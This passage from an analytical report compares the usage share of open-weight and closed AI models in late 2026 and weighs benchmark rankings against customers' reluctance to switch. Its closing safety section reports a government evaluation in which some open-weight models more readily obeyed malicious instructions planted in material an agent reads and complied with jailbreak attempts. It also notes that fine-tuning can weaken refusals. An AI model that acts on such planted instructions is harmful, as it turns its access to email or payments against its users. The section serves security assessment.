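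Village's ranking also gives no credit to a close second. If a closed model scores 51 at 2.0 cents a task and an open-weight model scores 50 at 2.1 cents, the open-weight model wins no budgets, but a customer who already uses it has little reason to change. Customers' costs may also differ from the evaluators'. An agent that rereads a long history benefits more from cheap cached input than a short test would show, and a company with its own fine-tuned model can't transfer that fine-tuning to Luna.

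Customers may also have been slow to switch. Artificial Analysis reported on GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, about nine weeks before the 78% reading. If customers had begun leaving the older open-weight models then, and traffic had halved every six weeks, as Vercel's data suggest it does for models in general, those models would have kept only about 35% of their traffic by late November. They may well have lost the rest, but it apparently went to newer open-weight models such as V4.1 Flash rather than to closed ones. Terra had been available for less time, so a slow move to it remains possible.

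Monthly token shares by price band would help separate these explanations. If the equal weighting of budgets is the main cause of the clash, open-weight models should keep a large share of the cheapest band and a small share above it. If customers are just slow to switch, the open-weight share of each band should fall between December and February, as teams that used V4 Flash in the summer move to Luna or Terra. Tracking those teams would give the best evidence, since new customers could hide their departure in the totals. If the open-weight share stays high in every band through February and no new open-weight model regains the lead, the benchmarks probably don't measure something that developers value.

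### Safety and security

Published safety tests are less useful for understanding the shift, because they tend to cover older models than the ones developers are using. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. The center found the DeepSeek models much more likely than the American models it tested to obey malicious instructions planted in material an agent reads. The DeepSeek models were also more likely to comply with harmful requests when users tried common ways of getting round their safety training.

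The results may not apply to the traffic of late 2026, which came mainly from V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash rather than the versions tested. The risk from planted instructions matters more now that agents produce most of the tokens, because an agent with access to email or payments can act on what it reads. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model also needs to test its own version, because further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data look harmless.
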